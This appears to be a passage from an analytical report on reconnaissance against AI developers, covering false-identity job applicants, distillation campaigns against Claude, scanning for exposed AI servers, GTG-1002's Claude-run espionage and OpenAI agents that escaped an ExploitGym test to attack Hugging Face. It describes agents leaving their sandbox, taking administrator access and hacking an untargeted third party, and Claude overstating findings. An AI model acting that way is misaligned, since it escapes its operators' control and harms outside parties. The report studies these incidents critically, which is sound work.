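Both campaigns had fewer than ten known targets, so the hackers had chosen whom to write to. But malware on an OpenAI employee's computer could have given them access to code or internal systems, while the password of an export control expert at a law firm gives access to correspondence about export controls. SweetSpecter's campaign is therefore better evidence of interest in a developer's technology. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese state, because Axios described the group only as "Chinese-speaking" in 2024, and Chinese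 speakers may work for a criminal gang or for themselves.

### Applicants under false names

Someone who wants to get into a developer's systems can also apply for a job there. Before its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it had been, and expected to continue to be, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", Constantin reports. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company thinks such people could try to gain access to its proprietary information.

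American companies must disclose their risks before they sell shares to the public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to describe risks, while SpaceX used 38. Lawyers have a reason to include every risk they can think of, because investors who lose money will find it harder to sue over one the company disclosed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls much of the filing pro forma and repetitive.

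So a risk's presence on the list means little by itself. But the words "have been" state a fact, and a company can get into legal trouble for stating false facts to investors. The sentence is therefore good evidence that people have applied to Anthropic under false names. It doesn't say how many there were or give their nationalities, or show that Anthropic hired any of them or that they wanted its secrets.

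Many of the people who used false identities may have wanted a salary. North Korea sends IT workers to apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, and they pass their wages to the government. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight* puts the income at an estimated $800 million a year and mentions a warning that the State Department and the FBI issued with ten allied nations in July 2026.

The National Law Review's *Laptop Farms Highlight Identity Fraud Risks Of Remote Work* describes two court cases that show how this works. Employers mailed laptops to American addresses, where accomplices connected them to the internet so that workers abroad could log in. One scheme used at least 80 stolen American identities, reached more than 100 companies and earned over $5 million, or about $50,000 per company. The other reached more than 300 companies and earned over $17 million, or about $57,000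 per company. These sums look more like wages than payment for trade secrets, and people who apply to hundreds of companies can't have studied each one closely.

A developer still can't ignore such an applicant, because someone who takes the job for the money has the same access as a spy and could copy files or sell his login. Rules against hiring foreigners wouldn't help much when the applicant uses a real American's identity papers. Meeting candidates in person would stop many of these schemes, but it wouldn't stop a state from sending a trained engineer under his own name.

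Mondaq also cites security researchers who reported that the number of companies these workers had infiltrated rose 220% over 12 months. Part of the rise may come from better detection, since a company that first checks its remote staff after an FBI warning may find infiltrators it had previously missed.

North Korean operatives have also posed as employers. In November 2025 the security company Validin found a fake recruitment site that copied a well-known hiring platform and advertised invented jobs at American AI and cryptocurrency firms, including one for a product manager working on Claude. Lyngaas (2025) reports in *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* that the operators wanted lasting access to applicants' computers before the applicants started a new job. Candidates expect to run coding tests that interviewers send them, and many wouldn't report anything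 odd because they don't want their current employer to know they are looking for another job. Validin's chief executive knew of no victims at the time.

Applications for the Claude job would have helped the site's operators choose targets, because each applicant would have revealed their employer, their skills and their hope of joining an AI developer.

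## What outsiders learn from a developer's public services and publications

Outsiders can learn about a developer without deceiving anyone. Anyone with an account can question the developer's models, and the answers show what the models can do and what they refuse to do. American officials and developers say that Chinese AI companies have done this millions of times. Research papers and safety reports are even easier to use, because reading them doesn't require an account.

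### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

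| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers against set criteria, replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, using tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

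MiniMax made about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made less than 1%. The average account had about 700 exchanges, which wouldn't look odd for a programmer who uses Claude every day. The pattern became clear only across accounts, when hundreds of them sent variations of the same request, aimed at the same narrow skill.

On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) since at least late 2024 by questioning models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic's.

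### Testing for altered answers

Most of this was collection, but the agencies also describe something closer to reconnaissance. They write that the operators used "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". CyberInsider describes these frameworks as quality control designed to detect when a developer had degraded or altered its answers.

A developer that suspects an account of distillation can close it, but this alerts the operator. The developer can instead keep the account open and make the answers slightly worse. A model trained on those answers will be worse too, and the distiller may not find out until after paying for the training. So distillers have a good reason to test the answers before training on them. If the quality has dropped, they learn that the developer suspects them, and perhaps something about why.

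Testing also has an innocent purpose. Any company that pays for training data wants to know whether the data is good, and a faulty update can make a model's answers worse. A quality check alone is therefore weak evidence that someone is studying a developer's defences. The agencies, however, claim that the operators built these checks to find countermeasures.

Anthropic also cites MiniMax's response to a new model as evidence of close attention. When Anthropic released the model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies took this as a sign that MiniMax was actively monitoring Anthropic. But companies publicize new models widely, so MiniMax could have learned about this one from the news. The speed of the switch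 is better evidence that MiniMax had prepared for new releases in general.

### One query, two uses

The SolarWinds attackers spent months learning how the company made software before they changed any of it. A distiller can learn about its target while collecting training data, without a separate period of preparation. If it asks Claude to fix a piece of code, the reply is a training example. Even if it only wanted the code, the distiller also learns from the reply whether the account still works, whether the model refuses that kind of request, and whether the answer is as good as last week's.

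This makes it hard to say how long the reconnaissance lasted before the attack, because the two could begin with the same question.

The agencies classified the conduct with MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE maintains alongside ATT&CK. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists ten ATLAS tactics from the advisory. They include discovery, collection and exfiltration (getting the data out), but not reconnaissance. The omission follows from MITRE's definitions, since someone with a working account can already reach the system. But having an account on a service open to the public is very different from having access to SolarWinds' email.

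Unlike someone reading staff profiles on social media, a distiller has to send every question to the developer's computers or to a cloud company that works with the developer. The developer can therefore count and compare the questions and give misleading answers. The agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers.

SecureWorld notes that, under the advisory, companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when their answers have been altered, but should not tell suspected distillers, who could then work around the change. This requires a company to know which of its heaviest users are researchers. If it gets this wrong, a researcher might publish a study of a model's abilities without knowing that the company had deliberately weakened them.

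Ordinary customers have a similar problem. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that companies would be giving worse service to people they had proved nothing against, and that a customer suspected by mistake would have no way to know.

Even a very accurate filter could flag many innocent requests. Anthropic reports that its filter for extraction attempts has a false positive rate below 0.1%. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of a million requests are extraction attempts. A filter that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag about 1,100 requests, about 1,000 of them innocent. A customer can complain if the company openly blocks a request, but not if it secretly gives a worse answer.

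### Making the tests expensive

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company focused on protecting Claude's reasoning, the notes the model writes before it answers, because these are the most valuable training material. Anthropic also made it harder for distillers to probe that reasoning repeatedly, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

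Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for some of the requests it blocks. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that the charge is meant to make repeated testing costly. Such reconnaissance usually costs attackers almost nothing. Customers whom the filter flags by mistake also pay. Anthropic acknowledges turning away significant revenue from malicious networks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

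KultureGeek also points out that no independent party has audited the 90 to 99% figure. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would also fall if distillers got better at looking like ordinary customers. The figure excludes what they take from other developers. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to these campaigns, but that count doesn't show how much extraction Anthropic missed.

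In *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), RAND doubts that such defences will be enough and argues that governments may need broader policies. It says that making distillation more expensive, or the resulting models worse, is unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. That seems right for a company that would otherwise have to pay for years of research. But a defence can still be worthwhile if it delays the copy or keeps some abilities out of it.

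### China's denial, and the quality of the evidence

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the allegations to hold back Chinese AI.

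The companies have said very little. None of the six answered The Next Web's requests for comment. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded to Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, and Z.AI didn't immediately reply to Reuters in October. A company might stay silent on its lawyers' advice whether or not it had done anything wrong.

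The agencies also call distillation legitimate, so the ministry's point about the technique doesn't answer their main charge, which is about how the companies obtained access and how much they took. American developers have done something similar to each other. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

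Anthropic says it has high confidence in attributing the attacks to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It relied on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. It identified the other two companies partly from public information, matching the data to the profiles of senior Moonshot staff and comparing the timing of the activity with MiniMax's product plans.

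Outsiders can't check the rest. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The advisory has the backing of three agencies, but some of its details, such as MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's post, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

The advisory also contains dates that can't be right. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details about who copied what and when, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

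There is less evidence about the Chinese government's role. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld calls an inference, not a documented finding. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says Beijing tacitly encourages the practice. That goes further than the agencies' summary, since a government can know what its companies are doing without having asked for it.

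### Scanning for exposed AI services

Distillers chose particular developers and skills, but other people search the internet for any AI service left open. A company that uses several models may send all its requests through one server, which holds the login details for its paid accounts. If the company sets up the server badly, strangers can use the models at its expense.

The newsletter article *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* quotes a report by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, on a search for servers that would give access to AI models. From 28 December 2025, scans from two internet addresses checked for access to any of more than 70 models, producing 80,469 sessions in eleven days. GreyNoise argued that 80,000 requests "represent investment" and concluded that a professional was building lists of targets.

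The sessions averaged only about five a minute, which one cheap computer could manage. The same two addresses had earlier been used to exploit known software flaws, which is better evidence of bad intent than the number of sessions.

The scan's targets are weak evidence of a plan to attack a developer. The badly configured servers belong to developers' customers, and breaking into them wouldn't reveal how a developer trains its models or who works there. The scan also covered nearly every major model family, including Llama, which Meta lets people download. Someone studying Anthropic, for example, would have no reason to look for Llama.

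The scanner tested the services by asking which model they were and how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a question that weaker models were notorious for getting wrong. The newsletter's author infers that the scanner wanted access to good models and was probably a criminal looking for money. This reconnaissance targeted the users of AI rather than its developers.

### What papers and reports give away

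MITRE ATLAS describes attackers who search research papers, preprints and technical blogs to learn how an organisation uses AI. This helps them choose a target or tailor an attack. For example, many companies build products by fine-tuning an openly available model on their own data. If a company's engineers name the original model in a paper, an attacker can download that model and practise on it, because it is very similar to the one in the product.

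MITRE advises organisations to limit what they publish about the technology in their products. It also suggests they consider limiting information about their premises, researchers' names and department structure, because an outsider may be able to infer technical details from it.

This advice is easy for a bank with a fraud detector to follow, since hardly anyone expects a bank to publish papers about its detector. An AI developer that followed it strictly would have to remove the authors' names from its research and say almost nothing about how its models work. It would lose recruits and credit for its discoveries, and the public would know less about a technology that the developer itself may describe as dangerous.

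The case for openness is strongest for safety claims. A developer has a commercial interest in saying that its safeguards work, and outsiders can't judge the claim unless they know what the developer tested and how. For example, outsiders can learn little from Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99% unless they know how the company recognises extraction, but a full explanation would also help distillers.

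Openness also lets developers learn from each other. If one company keeps a good defence secret, distillers can go to another company, and the copied model may be just as dangerous. Developers can solve this problem without publishing the defence by sharing it privately, and the agencies recommend that they exchange information about distillers with each other and with cloud companies. University researchers, journalists and customers can't join these private exchanges, so they don't benefit from them.

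Neither attackers nor the developer know every request that gets past a language model's safeguards, so a developer that publishes the ones it has found gives attackers a head start. Cryptographers have long objected to relying on secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this standard, a safeguard that works only while nobody understands it isn't a good safeguard. The standard is hard to apply to language models, because they don't have anything quite like a key.

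How long secrecy lasts depends on how easily an attacker can test what the developer is hiding. A distiller with thousands of accounts can keep questioning a model and comparing its answers, so the developer can't expect to hide its safeguards for long. An intruder, by contrast, may get only one chance to test a data centre's alarms, and may go to prison for trying. A developer therefore has more to gain from secrecy about its buildings and networks than about what its models refuse.

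### What the law lets developers withhold

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights. But RAND recommends keeping the weight protections secret from SL4 upwards. The law lets a developer remove passages when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

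Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI publish summaries of their safety framework and of their reports on particular models where this is needed to deal with serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or security, or expose sensitive commercial information. They send the fuller documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

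Both arrangements let a developer withhold details that would help attackers, but a developer could also use them to avoid embarrassment, for example by removing a passage about a bad test result and claiming that it would help hackers. Under the European code, an official can compare the summary with the full document, while in California the developer first decides what to remove, and the full text may stay in its files unless someone has a reason to demand it.

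### One test, published in two ways

What outsiders can learn depends heavily on exactly what a developer publishes, as a test in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* shows. OpenAI used automated attacks to try to recover its models' protected reasoning. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

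Customers and regulators can learn from these two numbers that the original safeguards failed in this test more often than they worked, which OpenAI had no commercial reason to advertise before it had a better result. They can also work out that, if the attacks in the test were typical, an attacker would have needed about two attempts for each success against the old safeguards and about 500 against the new ones. The improvement makes large-scale copying much more expensive, though someone who wanted only a few examples might still get them.

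The numbers help an attacker very little, because they don't show how any of the attacks worked. They would help more if OpenAI still offered the older model with its original safeguards, since the 54% would then identify it as the weaker target.

If OpenAI had published the successful attacks word for word before it updated the safeguards, most readers would have learned hardly anything beyond the 54% figure, while a distiller would have had tested attacks to use the same day. The benefits and risks would have been closer to even if OpenAI had published them after the update. Outside researchers could have rerun the attacks to check OpenAI's claim, and other developers could have tried them on their own models. But a distiller could also have tried them on those models, some of which might still have had the same weakness.

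## AI used by human attackers: the 2025 campaign run through Claude

Distillers question a model to copy it, but other attackers use a model to help with their work, including studying their targets. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group of hackers was using Claude to break into other organisations. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November.

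### About thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, some at major technology companies and government agencies, but didn't name any victims.

Nobody has publicly identified an AI developer among these targets, though the group may have attacked one, since several of the largest technology companies train their own models. In the hearing transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models, testified under oath that the hackers had misused Claude but had not got into Anthropic. He wrote in his statement that all American frontier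 developers are targets for infiltration, but gave no examples.

### Who did what

A person entered the name of a target. The attackers' own software, which Anthropic calls a framework, then split the job into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude. The framework also tracked progress so that work could continue over several days.

| Stage | Claude's part | The human operators' part |
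|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Listed the target's systems, examined how users log in, looked for possible weaknesses | Read the results and decided whether to attack |
| Break-in | Prepared and tested the attack | Approved it |
| Discovery | Mapped the internal network, picked out valuable databases, collected login details | Approved the use of those details to go further |
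| Theft | Sorted data by its value to an intelligence service | Decided what to take |
| Records | Wrote up each stage | Probably passed the access on to other teams |

Claude studied several targets at once and catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints (points where software accepts requests). Anthropic's account describes only reconnaissance of infrastructure. It doesn't mention any research into who worked at the targets or what pressures they were under.

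In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, from the first scan to exploring the network after the break-in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours stealing a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the task. Anthropic estimates in its shorter post about the campaign that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion.

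Anthropic says Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain how it measured this. If we count time, people did between 1% and 14% of the work in the two examples. In his testimony, Graham treats the figure as a share of tasks. By that measure, reading a report and approving a break-in might count as much as hours of scanning.

The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system. Anthropic hasn't published how many people built the framework or how long they took. Preparing the campaign may therefore have taken a long time, even though the reconnaissance of each target was short.

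Klein and Graham both estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people. This fits the upper end of Anthropic's range, because someone who does 10% of a job directs ten people's worth of work, while someone who does 20% directs five. The figure is a rare real-world estimate of N × V in Kumar's formula, the number of agents times their speed. RAND's OC3 team also consists of ten experienced professionals, though this operator had a framework that a state-sponsored group had built for the purpose.

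There is less evidence about speed. Anthropic writes that Claude did the reconnaissance in a fraction of the time human hackers would have needed, but does not give a figure. The company also wrote in its original post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

### The cost of checking everything

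Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham told Congress that the operators therefore had to spend more time checking its results.

Suppose Claude reports 100 findings about a company, 30 of them false, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each one. The operator doesn't know which 30 are false, so he has to check all 100. That takes 25 hours, of which only seven and a half are spent on false findings. If the model improves and only ten findings are false, he still has to check all 100. He saves time only once he trusts the model enough to stop checking, or to check just a sample.

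If the attacker skips the checks, he could set off an alarm by trying a login that doesn't exist, or waste his later work by planning a break-in around a database that isn't there.

Software can do some of the checking, such as testing whether a password works. Judging whether a document is really secret or whether an employee resents his manager is harder. Errors in technical reconnaissance should therefore become easy to catch sooner than errors in research on people.

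Guo and colleagues' 2025 survey had found that AI agents showed potential in practical tests of reconnaissance but were still limited. GTG-1002 got into a handful of organisations with a tool that had these limits. It had 30 targets, so it did not need to get into most of them.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders can use to look for the same intruder. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary on the University of Melbourne's website, points out that the best reports on intrusions include such indicators. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher,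 said that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and existing tools could already detect them.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had agreements, and didn't want to make them public. Graham later said under oath that the recipients included other frontier AI developers. Competitors therefore had some of the evidence and could have objected, though ordinary readers still can't check the story.

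Published indicators would have helped defenders and might have supported the attribution to China. They wouldn't have shown how much of the work Claude did, because the best evidence for that is in Anthropic's own logs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, addressed that issue more directly in a post quoted by CyberScoop. She asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. Anthropic has answered these questions only in general terms.

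Anthropic also stood to gain from disclosing the campaign. Jones (2025) argued in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing* that the story advertised Claude's lead over its rivals and that such disclosures had improved Anthropic's reputation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Graham, testifying about the campaign, argued for keeping advanced chips from China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

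LeCun himself worked for a competitor of Anthropic. Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed for a time and that Claude had made things up, and it had little commercial reason to invent either failure. The basic account is therefore credible, but the 80 to 90% figure and the ten-person team are estimates by an interested party.

The attribution to the Chinese state has some support beyond Anthropic's statement that the infrastructure matched. The operators worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks, and stopped for weekends and a Chinese holiday, but many people in China who don't work for the state keep the same hours. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted the publicity. Graham said they used Claude because it was better than what they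 had at home. His explanation is simpler, though it also suits his argument about chips.

### The same method in other hands

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It claimed that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated.

| Case | Attackers, according to Anthropic | Scale |
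|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian spies, apparently the group known as Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment | Data from thousands of organisations, taken through one software supplier |
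| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in one campaign |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 |

This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. But Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no overall figures for misuse. Anthropic chose the cases because they were the most notable and novel. The cases show that spies, criminals and an activist have all worked this way, but not how many others do.

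The GTG-50014 criminals collected ways into systems first and then found out which systems they could reach, the reverse of the usual order of reconnaissance. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, already had a supplier when they looked for a way to use it. One GTG-50014 operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for login details that the developers had left inside by mistake. Claude then helped the criminals understand the systems they got into. In one case they went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

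Another member of the group broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, he also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. By comparison, the SVR spent 14 months inside SolarWinds before it sent out the tampered update. This comparison exaggerates AI's speed advantage because the SVR's spies, unlike the criminals, had to stay hidden.

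Publicly available attack frameworks help explain how the method spread. In an invented example, building a private framework takes 2,000 hours and cuts the human time needed per target from 40 hours to two. At 38 hours saved per target, the framework saves time overall only from the 53rd target onwards, well beyond the 30 or so targets that Anthropic found in 2025. Someone who downloads a framework and sets it up in 50 hours saves time overall from the second target onwards.

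Some of the 2026 attackers also automated part of the checking. GTG-50020's software retested each reported way in to see whether it worked, and GTG-10007 told its agents to provide evidence for the flaws they found. Anthropic gives no error rates, so we can't tell how much time this saved.

In one respect GTG-10007 went further than the 2025 campaign, because its reconnaissance ran continuously and each sweep added targets for the next. The operators only had to set the scope. They limited their hands-on intrusions to victims in China, so most of the foreign organisations they studied seem to have experienced reconnaissance but no hands-on intrusion, at least before Anthropic closed the accounts. The operators still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as what to do with the results, and they directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

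### An attempt to reach an unreleased Claude

GTG-50020 is the only one of these cases in which Anthropic describes AI companies as the main target. The attacker had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology platforms. He then broke into a system that an AI vendor used for testing models and took the keys to its paid accounts with several AI providers. From the same infrastructure, he attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes to it, all of which failed.

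A criminal was after a developer's unreleased model, but we don't know whether he attacked any developer's own systems, because Anthropic didn't name the 30 companies or state whether any of them trains its own models. Anthropic says he never compromised its systems. He wanted to use the model, which is different from copying its weights.

This campaign involved very little study of individual targets. The attacker had found one approach that worked and repeated it with small changes, at a rate of seven or eight companies a day. Attacks that take little effort can replace reconnaissance as well as speed it up, because an attacker who can try every target doesn't need to find out first which ones are vulnerable. That works less well when only a few organisations have what the attacker wants.

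### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Microsoft gives some support for the Russian case. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* reports that in August 2026, before Anthropic's account appeared, Microsoft said AI had helped conduct a significant portion of operations by hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute that group to the SVR, the service behind the SolarWinds intrusion. According to Anthropic, the group now uses AI to gather public information and build lists of people to deceive.

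Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president who testified alongside Graham, said that state-backed hackers had until recently used AI mainly for ordinary tasks such as research and troubleshooting. Over the past year, Google had also found malicious software that called on AI models while running. This evidence confirms that attackers were relying more heavily on AI, but not that an AI system had carried out most of a spying campaign.

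Martin reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI would transform hacking within months. These agencies are well informed, but their warning is a forecast and doesn't verify any of Anthropic's cases.

The most useful independent evidence comes from Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which recovered attackers' instructions to AI models from computers the attackers had used. Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what he could achieve with AI, whereas Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Novices ended up with tools that worked poorly and that they couldn't improve. One man, whom Talos judged an experienced email operator but a fairly inexperienced programmer, was building a system to find out which of millions of email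 addresses were still active. He spent much of his time getting the AI to fix problems it had caused.

Both companies saw a skewed sample, because Talos could study only attackers careless enough to leave their records behind and Anthropic picked its most striking cases. Their findings also conflict less than the headline claims suggest. The two undergraduates in GTG-10007 were studying computing, and one had worked at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The evidence so far suggests that AI lets a moderately skilled person do the work of a team, but the evidence that it turns a beginner into a spy is much weaker.

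### What cheaper reconnaissance changes

Anthropic observed attackers studying dozens of organisations with little human labour and breaking into some of them within hours. It couldn't observe how long the same people would have taken, or how many organisations they would have studied, without AI. The claim that AI makes attackers study more targets is therefore inferred from the labour AI saves, though the inference is fairly safe.

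If a gang expects a 2% chance of stealing $100,000 from a small company, the attempt is worth $2,000 to it on average. If studying the company costs $5,000, the gang will leave it alone, but if AI reduces that cost to $500, the gang will try. Cheaper reconnaissance most affects companies that used to be too small to be worth attacking, which could include an AI developer's contractors. It changes less for the developer itself, which was already a valuable target.

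AI agents also make it harder to judge attackers' capability by how long they prepare. On RAND's scale, time and capability rise together, so a defender might take months of careful study as a sign that the attacker is a state. But a student can now leave agents running for months at little cost, and a state can finish the technical part of its research in an afternoon.

AI mainly speeds up reconnaissance that consists of reading and scanning. It could have produced Igor D'iu's list of home addresses in minutes, but somebody would still have had to sit in the café. Recruiting an employee or waiting for a supplier's next release also takes about as long as before. A developer can therefore learn more about an attacker from the kind of information collected than from how long it seems to have taken to collect.

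When attackers use a commercial model, defenders gain an advantage because the developer receives all the requests and can connect reconnaissance against different targets. A bank targeted by GTG-1002 couldn't have known that the group was also studying 29 other organisations. But GTG-1002 ran its reconnaissance through Anthropic's service, and Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and notified affected organisations.

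Attackers can remove this advantage by running a model on their own computers, or greatly reduce it by using someone else's account. The activist in GTG-50029 worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed his requests with those of the keys' real owners, so his reconnaissance appeared in the developer's records under the names of paying customers.

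## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face as a target without anyone having given it to them. About three days after they first searched it for useful material, they were taking data from its servers. In the espionage campaign run through Claude, by contrast, people chose the targets and an AI model studied them.

Hugging Face runs a website where companies, universities and hobbyists publish AI models and datasets. Some of the datasets are private, and others are open only to people whose access requests the owner has approved. OpenAI was one of Hugging Face's customers.

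### The test the agents were taking

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has broken into its target by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden there. Under the instructions, each agent could use only the flaw it had been given, and would fail if it got the flag any other way.

OpenAI wanted to find the limit of what its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents. About 5% of the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

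Many of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. The agents rarely gave up, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among the 198 unsolved ones. While looking for another way to pass, agents left the closed environment OpenAI had built for the test.

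### From the first note to OpenAI's discovery

Three reports cover most of what is known. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it didn't know who had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The third report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day. It describes what two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

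| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note on a shared OpenAI server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents in another research project get onto the internet and write to Hugging Face with logins that its users had exposed |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the shared server |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI investigates an outage and rebuilds the server, which erases the agents' notes |
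| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
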